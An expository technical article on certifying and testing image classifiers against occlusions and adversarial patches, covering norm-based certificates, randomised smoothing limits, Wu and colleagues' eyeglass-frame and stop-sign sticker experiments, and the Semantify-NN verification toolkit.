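The Madry Lab invited attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model, on the condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped this condition and used an attack that keeps the L1 norm of the change small. The model misclassified the resulting images, which had large changes to individual pixels but very little visible distortion.

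### Squares and scattered pixels under L0

The L0 norm doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are, so the radius of 25 that covers every 5×5 square also covers every other choice of 25 pixels. This includes many more images than the squares alone.

The top-left corner of a 5×5 square can be in any of 28 − 5 + 1 = 24 rows and 24 columns, which gives 576 positions. The number of ways to choose any 25 pixels out of 784 is

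784! / (25! × 759!) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁴⁷.

Only about one in 10⁴⁴ of the possible choices of pixels forms a square. A program can easily test all 576 black squares, but it couldn't test all 10⁴⁷ choices, even if it only ever turned the chosen pixels black.

This rules out checking the choices one by one, but a proof can still cover all of them together. In their work on patches, Chiang and colleagues give a bound that does this. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Since a pixel can change by at most 1, changing it moves the sum by at most the absolute value of its weight. If an attacker may change any k pixels, the sum moves by at most the total of the k largest absolute weights. One short calculation per neuron therefore covers every choice of k pixels, and ordinary interval bounds are used from the next layer on.

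On MNIST, a small fully connected network, in which every first-layer neuron takes every pixel as input, reached 90.8% certified accuracy against changes to any four pixels and 86.8% against changes to any ten. When the four pixels had to form a 2×2 square, certified accuracy was 91.5%. That is only 0.7 percentage points higher, even though there are 729 positions for a 2×2 square and about 16 billion ways to choose any four pixels. The number of possible attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be.

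The bound's weakness is that it considers the worst k pixels separately for each neuron. These pixels may differ between neurons, so the bound allows for more damage than any real attacker could do. This weakness affects convolutional networks most. With 3×3 filters, each first-layer neuron takes input from only nine pixels, so for k of nine or more the bound is at least as loose as if every pixel in the image could take any value. A network of this kind had a certified accuracy of 75.9% against four free pixels. Chiang and colleagues tested at most ten free pixels, fewer than the 25 in a 5×5 square.

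### A 1 and a 7 in the same L2 ball

The L2 ball of radius 5 around a digit is much smaller than the set of all images, but it can contain digits of another class. Suppose a 1 is drawn as a single upright stroke. Adding a white bar eight pixels long and three pixels thick at the top turns it into a 7. The bar changes 24 pixels by 1 each, so the L2 distance between the two digits is √24 ≈ 4.9. A classifier that is robust within radius 5 of this 1 must therefore classify the 7 as a 1.

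Black squares create no such conflict between these two digits. A 5×5 square can cover at most five columns of the eight-pixel bar, so at least three stay visible. Covering part of the 1 never produces a bar. A classifier could therefore, in principle, label both digits correctly wherever the square is placed, but not throughout both L2 balls.

The example is invented, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same problem with real models. It presents MNIST digits altered within the norm bound of models with adversarial training or certified robustness. A group of people labeled these digits differently than the models did.

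Existing methods already have high error at radii well below 5. According to *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, the best certifiably robust MNIST model on a public leaderboard had an error of 27% at L2 radius 1.52 and 44% at radius 2.0. The lower bound on the error is zero at both radii, so overlapping balls don't explain these errors. Better training or tighter proofs might therefore reduce the error at radius 2, but at radius 5 some pairs of digits may be impossible for any method to separate robustly.

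### How far randomised smoothing can reach

Randomised smoothing is the usual way to obtain L2 certificates for large networks, and *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still called it the state of the art. The method makes many copies of an image, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that the underlying classifier gives most often.

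Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the majority label is safe. If the classifier gives the top label to at least a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, the majority label can't change under any perturbation whose L2 size is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. With σ = 0.5 and 97.7% of the votes, the certified radius is therefore about 1.

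The worst case in the proof is the classifier that loses votes fastest among those consistent with p, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For this classifier, a perturbation of size d reduces the top label's share of votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. That share stays above one half exactly when d is below R.

The radius has a ceiling because p is estimated from a sample. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the true share p may be slightly under 100%. The chance of n matching labels is pⁿ, so a program that accepts a risk α of a false certificate can claim only p ≥ α^(1/n). Cohen and colleagues use n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, which gives p ≥ 0.99993 and a largest possible radius of 3.81σ, even for a classifier that never changes its label.

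Dividing the L2 size of an occlusion by 3.81 gives the smallest noise level that could certify robustness to it. The table's larger case is a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 colour photograph, which covers about 2% of the picture and contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, the L2 size is √(3,072 × 0.25) = √768 ≈ 27.7.

| Change | L2 size | σ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Black square over 15 white pixels of a digit | 3.9 | 1.02 |
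| Black square over 25 white pixels of a digit | 5 | 1.31 |
| 32×32 colour patch, each value changed by 0.5 | 27.7 | 7.27 |
| 32×32 colour patch, each value changed by 1 | 55.4 | 14.5 |

Black and white differ by only 1, so noise with σ = 7.27 is typically seven times larger than the strongest contrast in the photograph. Averaging the pixels in 16×16 blocks would reduce the noise to about 0.45 but leave a picture of only 14×14 blocks. To reach the ceiling, the classifier would have to give all 100,000 noisy copies the same label.

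The largest σ in Cohen and colleagues' main ImageNet results is 1.00. At that setting, the smoothed classifier labelled 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy at L2 radius 3.0 was 12%. The L2 norm of the patch in the example is about nine times that radius.

More samples help very little. Raising the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 5σ takes about 24 million noisy copies per image, and certifying against the patch would still require σ above 5.5. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies. At the same speed, 24 million would take more than seven hours.

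Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because they have more pixels to average over. Doubling the height and width roughly doubles the σ at which the content stays recognisable. But a patch covering the same part of the scene has four times as many pixels and twice the L2 size, so the σ it requires also doubles.

No proof could get a larger guarantee from the same votes. Cohen and colleagues show that for every perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same top-label share would change its majority label. A larger guarantee needs more information about the classifier or a different kind of noise. A patch larger than R may still fail, but the votes alone can't prove that it will. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found in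 tests that smoothing gave limited protection against physical attacks.

### Interval bounds and the all-black image

Interval bounds don't use norms. A verifier gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit, then calculates limits for every neuron, layer by layer. To find a neuron's lower limit, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, this proves that the network classifies every image within the pixel limits correctly.

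The obvious way to describe a black square in an unknown position is to give each pixel an interval of possible values. A pixel either keeps its value or turns black, so its interval runs from 0 to its original value. This applies to every pixel, including those in the corners, because each is covered by some position of the square.

The box formed by these intervals contains every combination of values within the limits, so the box around every digit includes the all-black image, in which all pixels are 0. As with the grey image, the verifier can therefore certify only digits that have the same label as the all-black image. The problem is even worse if the square can have any colour or pattern, because each interval then runs from 0 to 1 and the box contains all images.

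Suppose an image has two white pixels, each with value 1, and a black square one pixel wide covers one of them. The classifier outputs "stroke" if the two values add up to more than 0.5. The sum is 1 whichever pixel is covered, so the label stays the same. But the combined intervals let each pixel range from 0 to 1 independently, so the sum could be 0 and the proof fails. The intervals leave out the fact that the square can blacken only one pixel at a time.

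Checking each position separately restores this information. For the digit, the verifier builds 576 boxes, each with 25 uncertain pixels and 759 fixed ones. A box contains the all-black image only if all the digit's white pixels fit inside that box's square. Boxes are useful only when the square's content is unknown. Chiang and colleagues' certified defence uses one box for each patch position.

Their appendix also shows what happens when some positions are merged. Training with a separate bound for each position is slow, so they tried combining neighbouring positions after the first layer, keeping the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each neuron. For 5×5 patches on MNIST, they report:

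| Positions merged in training | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 59.7% | 16.3 hours |
| 4 | 85.2% | 54.2% | 11.6 hours |
| 16 | 70.4% | 38.3% | 10.2 hours |

The final check still took each position separately, so the drop comes from training on looser bounds. With 2×2 patches, merging 16 positions lowered certified accuracy by only 1.7 points, from 91.6% to 89.9%, a smaller drop than with the larger patch.

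Splitting by position removes the artificial obstacle, but some pairs of digits still cannot be separated. If the bar of the 7 were only five pixels long, one black square could hide all of it and leave the same image as the 1. No classifier that reads both digits correctly could then be robust to black squares at that 7. Describing the perturbation differently would not help, because the square has removed the evidence that distinguishes the two digits.

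### When a norm certificate does cover an occlusion

A norm certificate covers an occlusion whenever the occluded image lies inside the ball. For L∞, this means no pixel behind the occluder changes by more than the radius. A black square on a black background meets this condition, and so does pale grey tape on a pale grey wall.

Multiform occlusions always qualify if the radius is at least their limit ε. Guo and colleagues write the new value of a pixel as

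x′ = x − s(x − ζ),

where s is the degree to which the occlusion covers the pixel, from 0 to 1, and ζ is the covering colour. In a multiform occlusion, ζ = x + Δ, with Δ between −ε and ε. Substituting this gives x′ = x + sΔ, so the pixel changes by at most ε. The result holds even when the occlusion lies between the grid lines and covers some pixels only partly.

An L∞ certificate of radius ε therefore covers multiform occlusions of every size, shape and position, including one that fills the whole image. So Guo and colleagues' objection to Lp norms is fair for high-contrast occlusions, but not for multiform occlusions with a small ε.

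L2 certificates can also cover multiform occlusions. A 5×5 multiform occlusion has an L2 size of at most √25 × ε = 5ε, so a certificate of radius 2.0 is enough for ε up to 0.4, the largest value that Guo and colleagues test. But either certificate proves more than the occlusion requires, so the classifier may be robust to every 5×5 multiform occlusion even if a verifier can't certify the full ball.

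Outside such cases, neither kind of robustness implies the other, as two very simple classifiers show:

- One classifier looks at a single pixel and answers "A" if its value is above 0.5. If the pixel is white, the answer survives every perturbation of L∞ or L2 size up to 0.49, but a black square over that pixel changes it.
- Another classifier averages all 784 pixels and answers "A" if the average is above 0.45. On the uniform grey image, a 5×5 patch of any content lowers the average by at most 25 × 0.5 / 784 ≈ 0.016, so the answer stays the same. Darkening every pixel by only 0.06 lowers the average to 0.44 and changes the answer.

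Digital images have a limited number of brightness levels, which creates one small exception. With 8 bits per pixel, two different values are at least 1/255 apart. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) uses this to show that robustness to any d changed values implies robustness to Lp perturbations of size d^(1/p)/255. For 25 changed pixels and L2, the implied radius is 5/255 ≈ 0.02. A black square over 25 white pixels has an L2 norm of 5, which is 255 times that radius.

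## Eyeglass frames and stop signs: testing models trained against norm-bounded attacks

A norm certificate seldom covers a high-contrast occlusion, but networks are often more robust than anyone can prove, so training against norm-bounded attacks might still help against stickers in practice. In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested this by training networks with the two leading norm-based methods of the time, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, and attacking them with patterned eyeglass frames and with stickers on stop signs. The training could plausibly have worked, since Tong and Vorobeychik had earlier found that norm-based training can protect malware detectors against realistic attacks.

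### Two attacks, simulated on digital images

The face network identifies ten people. Wu and colleagues took the photographs from VGGFace, a large face-recognition dataset, and kept 470 of them for testing, each 224×224 pixels. With no attack and no defence, the network labelled 98.9% of them correctly. The sign network classifies 16 kinds of US traffic sign from the LISA dataset, using 32×32-pixel images. It labelled 98.7% of 1,148 validation images correctly, including all 40 stop signs later used as targets in the sticker attack.

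Each attack may change only the pixels inside a fixed mask, but it can give them any valid value. For faces, the mask has the shape of the eyeglass frames from a 2016 attack by Sharif and colleagues and covers 6.5% of the picture, or about 3,260 pixels. For stop signs, it is a set of small rectangles from a 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The attacker knows the network completely. A program calculates how changing each pixel under the mask would affect the network's error, nudges those pixels in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this up to 300 times for faces and 1,000 times for stop signs. Any wrong label counts as a success.

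The team pasted the patterns into digital images instead of testing them on real glasses and signs. This favours the attacker, since a physical pattern would also have to work after being printed and from several angles.

The adversarial training perturbed the training images with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD works much like the sticker attack, but it changes every pixel and, after each step, pulls each one back to within a radius ε of its original value. The radii were 4 and 8 on a 0–255 scale. Training at 16 made no progress, so the team also tried a *curriculum* that starts at 4 and doubles the radius in stages up to 32. Smoothing used noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the 0–1 scale, with 1,000 noisy copies per image. Even a radius of 32 lets a pixel move by only about an eighth of its range, whereas the frames can turn a black pixel white.

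### Weak protection on faces, partial protection on signs

On faces, plain adversarial training with ε = 8 gave the best protection, but accuracy stayed under 40% against strong attacks. That network also labelled fewer than 70% of the faces correctly with no attack. The paper calls this a drop of about 20%, but from 98.9% it is nearer 30 points. Curriculum training kept much more of the clean accuracy but was far less robust. Smoothing gave little protection, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

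The stop signs went better. The table gives the best setting of each method:

| Network | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial training (curriculum up to ε = 16) | 97.0% | 57.5% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing (σ = 0.25) | 98.2% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

After 1,000 steps, the undefended network misclassified 30 of the 40 signs, while the smoothed one misclassified 15 on average and lost almost no clean accuracy. Norm-based methods can therefore give some protection against stickers, though most versions of adversarial training were at best slightly better than no defence.

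Each sign accounts for 2.5 points, so small differences in this table mean little. The results for smoothing also varied between runs, so Wu and colleagues averaged them over five runs.

### The wrong attack, or too hard a task?

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. Resisting every norm-bounded change may be too hard for networks to learn. Or networks may learn it reasonably well, but it may not help much against stickers because they are too different from the attack used in training.

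Results in the paper's appendix support the mismatch explanation. The team also attacked the same kinds of networks with the norm-bounded changes they had been trained on, and the networks held up much better. On faces, an L∞ attack with ε = 8 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, while the network with curriculum training up to ε = 16 kept 73.6%. An L2 attack of size 3 left the undefended network with 3.2% accuracy and the network smoothed with σ = 1 with 83.0%.

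These figures alone don't show that the norm-bounded attacks were as strong as the physical ones. A fairer comparison uses two attacks that reduce the undefended network's accuracy by about the same amount. On traffic signs, an L∞ attack with ε = 8 reduces it to 24.7%, and the sticker attack reduces it to 25%. The curriculum-trained network's accuracy is 86.8% under the L∞ attack but only 42.5% under the sticker attack. This is good evidence of a mismatch, although the L∞ test used all kinds of signs and the sticker test used only stop signs.

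By the same measure, however, smoothing protected the signs at least as well against stickers as against the L2 attacks it was designed for. The sign network smoothed with σ = 0.25 kept 62.5% accuracy under stickers and 55.7% under an L2 attack of size 1, which left the undefended network at 25.8%. Robustness to L2 attacks was still a poor guide to robustness to stickers, because σ = 0.25 was the best of the three noise levels against stickers but the worst against L2 attacks of size 1 or more.

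The appendix also omits L∞ tests on faces for the network with plain adversarial training at ε = 8, which did best against the eyeglass frames. It reports them only for the curriculum-trained networks.

The appendix also doesn't rule out the first explanation at large radii. With ε = 32, both kinds of adversarial training produced sign networks that misread more than 90% of the stop signs even without an attack. The two explanations probably apply at different radii. At small radii, networks can learn to resist norm-bounded changes, but those changes don't include stickers. A radius large enough to include stickers makes the training fail.

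### Training on rectangles instead

Wu and colleagues then replaced the norm-bounded attack with one that looks more like a sticker. In a *rectangular occlusion attack*, the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and chooses the noise inside it. The limit on the noise can be high enough to allow any pixel value. The rectangle is an adversarial patch, and the attacker chooses its content and position separately for each image.

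The attack slides a plain grey rectangle over the image, keeps the position where the network's error is highest, and then runs PGD inside the rectangle at that position. The rectangle covers about 10% of a face photograph or 5% of a sign. This method is much faster than running PGD at every position, but it may miss the worst patch, because the worst position for plain grey may not be the worst for a pattern. A faster version first shortlists 30 positions on a face, or 10 on a sign, where the error is most sensitive to the pixels. The defence is ordinary adversarial training on the resulting images.

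On stop signs, training with 7×7 squares raised accuracy after 1,000 attack steps from 25% to 90.5% with the full search and to 84% with the shortlist. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and to 95.8% with the shortlist. The full search therefore made errors on unaltered signs nearly six times as common, a serious drawback if most of the signs a car passes have no hostile stickers. On faces, this kind of training gave far higher accuracy under the frame attack than either norm-based method, and the best-known version (a 100×50 rectangle with the full search) still labelled 98.7% of unaltered faces correctly.

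Neither the frames nor the scattered stickers are shaped like the training rectangle, so the benefit isn't limited to that shape. The team also tested the defence against a large triangle, a mixture of triangles and a circle, and a heart that covered 8% of the face, and it worked well against these too.

#### A third attack with a movable patch

The last attack in the paper uses a square patch designed to work on many images. A program optimises one pattern on a few images so that the network gives them a chosen label, then pastes that pattern at random positions and angles on other images. The next table shows accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers. The networks in the last row were trained on squares placed using the shortlist.

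| Network | Faces, 5% | Faces, 10% | Faces, 20% | Signs, 5% | Signs, 10% | Signs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial training (curriculum up to ε = 16) | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
| Randomised smoothing (σ = 0.5) | 81.1% | 58.8% | 26.6% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 48.8% |
| Trained on rectangles | 97.5% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 70.2% |

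With a 5% patch, all eight adversarially trained face networks scored at least 23 points below the undefended one. On signs, five of the six adversarially trained networks scored above the undefended sign network. So whether norm-based training helps depends on the task and the size of the patch, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Smoothing does better here than the paper's summary shows. The summary lists σ = 1 as the best setting for faces, but σ = 0.5 had higher accuracy at every patch size from 5% to 20%.

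Training on rectangles gives the best results throughout, but its 92.2% score against a patch covering 20% of a face photograph is unreliable. Three other versions of the defence, with a different rectangle or search, scored between 57% and 81%. When the patch covered 25% of the photograph, two and a half times the area of the training rectangle, all four versions fell to between 24% and 44%.

Training on rectangles also did little to improve norm-bounded robustness on faces. Under an L∞ attack with ε = 4, the networks trained this way scored between 0.4% and 3.4%, and the undefended network scored 1.7%. On signs, the training helped somewhat, raising the score from 61.6% to between 77% and 80%. It is an empirical defence, so none of these figures is a guarantee.

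### How much of the damage came from hiding?

In all of these attacks, a program optimised the content of the covered region, so the frames and stickers add false evidence as well as hiding pixels. Wu and colleagues don't report a test with plain frames or blank stickers, so their experiment doesn't show how well networks trained against norm-bounded attacks handle missing evidence alone. These networks might often misidentify people wearing the optimised frames and still recognise people in ordinary glasses.

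The stop sign results partly show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the sticker's content rather than from the pixels it hides. The mask hides the same pixels after ten attack steps as after 1,000, yet the undefended network's accuracy falls from 42.5% to 25% in between, so those 17.5 points must come from the content. The earlier fall from 100% to 42.5% combines the effect of hiding pixels with that of the first ten steps, and the two can't be separated without a blank sticker for comparison.

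*ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a set of ready-made adversarial patches for testing classifiers, comes closer to a controlled comparison. The study tested 127 networks on ImageNet photographs with either optimised or random patches pasted onto them. With random patches, a network's clean accuracy predicted its accuracy under the patch well, however the network had been trained. With optimised patches, clean accuracy was a weaker predictor, and the norm-trained networks kept more of their clean accuracy than the trend implied. Norm-based training thus seems to slightly reduce the effect of a patch's adversarial content, with no comparable benefit when the patch only covers part of the image.

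Training on adversarial patches may also help with ordinary occlusion. *IPG* (2025) reports that, after such training, an object detector scored very high on both random noise and adversarial patches, but it had already seen those adversarial patches during training. These results leave open whether a network trained on adversarial patches would be any better at recognising a sign partly hidden by a branch.

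### Later tests of norm-trained networks

The 2019 experiments used small networks, ten faces and 40 stop signs, so the result might not hold for larger models. Later evidence on this is mixed, and the most striking results on each side have flaws.

*ImageNet-Patch* gives detailed figures for three norm-trained networks and three ordinary ones that had no part in the design of the patches:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Patch produces its target label |
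|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| Norm-trained ResNet-50 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Norm-trained ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Norm-trained ResNet-50 (Wong and colleagues) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

The ordinary networks lost 24 points of accuracy on average and the norm-trained ones 14 or 15. Because the norm-trained networks started lower, both groups had nearly the same accuracy under the patch, 47% and 46%. The clearest gain from norm training is in the last column, which shows that the patches almost never made a norm-trained network give the label the attacker wanted. This matters if the attacker needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, but much less if any wrong label is enough.

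This comparison is limited because the table has no ordinary ResNet-50, so the difference may partly come from the architecture. The patches were also optimised on three other networks and then reused, which is a much weaker attack than the one Wu and colleagues ran, which had full access to the network under test. More training data did better than norm-based training here. One network trained on a far larger collection of images fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%.

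*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which tested CLIP models, seems to show the opposite. It describes perturbations that an attacker computes once, on a collection of other models, and then applies to every image. Two of the CLIP image encoders it tested, FARE and TeCoA, had been fine-tuned against L∞ changes of up to 2/255. Averaged over eight datasets, an attack with a small L∞ limit (12/255) succeeded 13.4% of the time against FARE and 6.6% against TeCoA. Attacks that kept the L2 size small succeeded 58.3% and 27.0% of the time. With patches, success rose to 96.2% and 95.8%, compared with 96.0% for nine encoders without this fine-tuning, so on these numbers the fine-tuning gave no protection from patches.

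The problem is the size of the patch, because the attack penalises large patches but sets no maximum, and the paper doesn't state how much of the image they cover. Across the versions tested on the ordinary encoders, the success rate rose from 49.9% to 55.9% to 96.0% as the penalty dropped from 3 to 2 to 1 (in units of 10⁻⁵). The number of models used to compute the patch also doubled at each step, so either change could explain the increase.

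The success rates are also suspicious. FARE mislabelled 88.8% of the patched images in a ten-class dataset and 99.9% of those in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A program that gave every image the same label would do about as well, with error rates of about 90% and 99.9%. Either the patch completely determines the label or it covers so much of the image that little is left to classify. In the second case, no training method could have helped, so the result wouldn't count against norm-based training in particular.

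*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest apparent evidence that training against norm-bounded attacks also protects against occlusion. It tests the rectangular occlusion attack on networks that classify six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Under this attack, an undefended network scored 32.9% and one with adversarial training scored 87.5%. If that training had used norm-bounded attacks, these scores would contradict the results on faces and stop signs.

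The paper doesn't say which attack the training used in this test. In its main tests with full access to the network, each defended network trained on the kind of attack it later faced, so these networks probably trained on rectangles. The results on a second dataset, TinyImageNet, fit that reading, since the defended network scored 60.3% under attack, more than the undefended network's 56.8% on unaltered pictures. Most likely, Shao and colleagues confirmed the value of training on rectangles and didn't test whether norm-based training protects against them.

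Patches still easily mislead ordinary classifiers. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), they lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 29.8%, and a VGG-16's from 78.3% to 46.5%. Norm-based training now protects much better against norm-bounded attacks than it used to. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list a large Swin transformer that labels 79.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly and still gets 62.3% right under a strong L∞ attack with ε = 4/255, but they didn't test it on patches. A useful experiment would attack such a network with patches of a fixed, stated size, optimised on the network itself, and repeat the test with blank patches in the same positions.

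## Semantify-NN: checking a few parameters instead of every pixel

Training against norm-bounded attacks gave uneven protection from stickers, but verifiers built for norm balls may still be useful, because a norm can measure things other than pixels. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) restate changes such as "up to 0.2 brighter" in a form that these verifiers can already handle. Their toolkit, Semantify-NN, adds layers in front of the classifier and leaves the classifier and verifier unchanged.

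### Moving the norm from pixels to parameters

The earlier formula g(x, ε₁, …, εₖ) describes a changed image by k parameters. Once the image x is fixed, g takes k numbers and returns a picture, which the classifier f turns into scores. Chaining the two gives a longer network, f(g(x, ε)), whose only inputs are the k parameters. The verifier then looks for the largest δ at which the correct label c still outscores every other label j:

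f_c(g(x, ε)) − f_j(g(x, ε)) > 0 for every ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ.

This is the ordinary norm-ball problem, except that the ball contains settings of the parameters instead of images.

For this to work, g has to be made of the same parts as a neural network. Brightness and contrast are a simple case. If ε_b is the change in brightness and ε_c the change in contrast, each pixel x becomes

g(x, ε_b, ε_c) = min(max((1 + ε_c)x + ε_b, 0), 1).

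The minimum and maximum keep the result between black and white. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone. Two ReLUs per pixel are enough here:

g = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1), where a = x + x·ε_c + ε_b.

If a pixel has a value of 0.9 and the brightness rises by 0.2, then a is 1.1, the two ReLUs give 1.1 and 0.1, and the new pixel is 1.0, which is white. The layer contains the original pixel value as a fixed number, so the program has to build a new layer for each image it checks.

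#### What the extra layer preserves

Without the layer, a verifier given only the range of each pixel can fail to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same, even when it does. Suppose a classifier looks at two pixels, 0.5 and 0.4, and answers "A" if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.05. Changing the brightness by up to 0.2 in either direction shifts both pixels by the same amount, so the difference stays at 0.1 and the answer never changes. But the pixel ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6, also allow the first pixel to fall to 0.3 while the second rises to 0.6, so the proof fails.

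With the layer in place, a verifier that tracks how each neuron depends on ε_b can compute (0.5 + ε_b) − (0.4 + ε_b) = 0.1, and the brightness cancels out. Plain interval bounds don't track this dependence, so they would turn the new layer's output back into the same two pixel ranges. Mohapatra and colleagues correctly write that any norm-based verifier can be used with their layers, but the benefit depends on the verifier.

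The Semantify-NN experiments use verifiers based on *linear relaxation*, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper and lower limits on every score are then linear functions of the inputs, so shared terms can cancel.

### What pixel ranges cost: the hue test

The clearest measurement concerns hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel. Hue runs from 0 to 6 here, so one unit is 60°. The network in the next table classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and has six layers of 2,048 neurons each.

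| Method | Hue change | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, one pixel range for the whole image | 0.003 | 0.2° |
| Certified, a separate range for each pixel | 0.028 | 1.7° |
| Certified, added layer | 0.347 | 21° |
| Certified, added layer and splitting | 0.974 | 58° |
| Smallest change found by an attack | 1.456 | 87° |

"Splitting" means cutting the range of hues into short intervals and certifying each one separately. The attack tries hues on a grid, so it may miss a smaller change that also causes a misclassification. The true limit for this network is therefore between 58° and 87° on average. Nearly all of the shortfall in the first row came from how the problem was presented to the verifier, so that row alone could give the false impression that the network was extremely fragile.

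The gains are large but somewhat overstated. Mohapatra and colleagues claim that their method without splitting certifies changes 100 to 1,000 times larger than the direct use of norms does. But across their colour tests, the bounds with the added layer are about 40 to 110 times those with a single range for all pixels. For the last certified row, they list a 51-fold improvement over the version with a separate range for each pixel, but the bounds themselves give a factor of about 35.

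This test measures colour changes, not occlusion. A hue shift suits the method very well because it alters the whole picture through one number, so we can't use the figures to predict how much an added layer would help with a sticker.

### One pass also certifies the mixtures

Splitting matters because of a theorem about linear relaxation. If a verifier certifies a set S of images in one pass, using the same straight lines for all of them, it also certifies every pixel-by-pixel weighted average of those images. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of S.

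The proof is short. The verifier has a linear lower limit L for the correct label's score and a linear upper limit U for a rival's score, and it has shown that L is above U at every image in S. Take the average z of two images, x₁ and x₂. Because both limits are linear, their values at z are also averages:

L(z) = ½L(x₁) + ½L(x₂) > ½U(x₁) + ½U(x₂) = U(z).

The limits must also hold at z, and Mohapatra and colleagues show layer by layer that they do. Each neuron's input at z lies within the range the verifier already covers, so the straight lines still enclose the ReLU there. The correct label therefore has the highest score at z too.

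This restricts what a verifier can certify in one pass, because if some average belongs to another class, the proof would give it the wrong label. Mohapatra and colleagues show two images that a good classifier should label 3 and whose average it should label 8. For such a classifier, no linear-relaxation verifier can certify both images in the same pass, however tight its linear bounds are, so it has to verify them separately.

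Rotation is the worst case in the experiments. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers, the added layer alone certified a rotation of only 0.006°. Semantify-NN then divided the range into intervals of 0.5° and calculated the limits within each from 100 smaller pieces, which shared one set of straight lines to save time. This raised the certified rotation to 14.8°, well short of the 37.5° at which the attack succeeded.

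For a black square, the theorem is less of an obstacle. In the earlier example, the square covers one of two white pixels, and averaging the two possible occluded images gives both pixels a value of 0.5. Their sum is 1, above the classifier's threshold of 0.5 for "stroke". Every image in the convex hull has this same sum, whereas the box of pixel ranges also contains the all-black image. In general, averaging two images with squares in different places produces two half-darkened patches instead of two black ones. But even if the hull contains no images of another class, the verifier may fail to find a proof because its limits are too loose.

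The drawback of splitting is that running time grows with the number of intervals. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen later tested changes in colour, brightness and contrast, but not occlusion. They found that added layers are not enough for deep networks and large changes. Their program, VeeP, uses the success and running time of earlier intervals to choose the size of the next one. With a 90-minute limit, it certified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range, compared with 73% for equal intervals.

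### Occlusion by trying every square

Semantify-NN doesn't use an added layer for occlusion either. Because a square patch's position and side length are whole numbers, Mohapatra and colleagues can generate every occluded image and run the classifier on each. This gives an exact answer for those images without a norm verifier.

They report the average side of the certified square for eight networks. GTSRB is a collection of photographs of German traffic signs.

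| Images | Networks tested | Average side of square, in pixels | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4 | 10.6–11.6 | 0.44–0.71 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 | 3.3–3.4 | 0.66–1.28 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 1 | 2.7 | 0.14 s |

An 11×11 square covers about 15% of an MNIST image, and a square with a side of 3.3 pixels covers about 1% of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Mohapatra and colleagues don't state the colour of the patch, so we can't conclude from these sizes that digit classifiers are that much better at handling occlusion. Colour matters a great deal on MNIST, because a black square can only erase parts of the stroke, while a white one adds a large bright block wherever it is placed. The guide to their code, *Semantify-NN*, doesn't settle the question, since it has commands for colour changes and rotation but none for occlusion.

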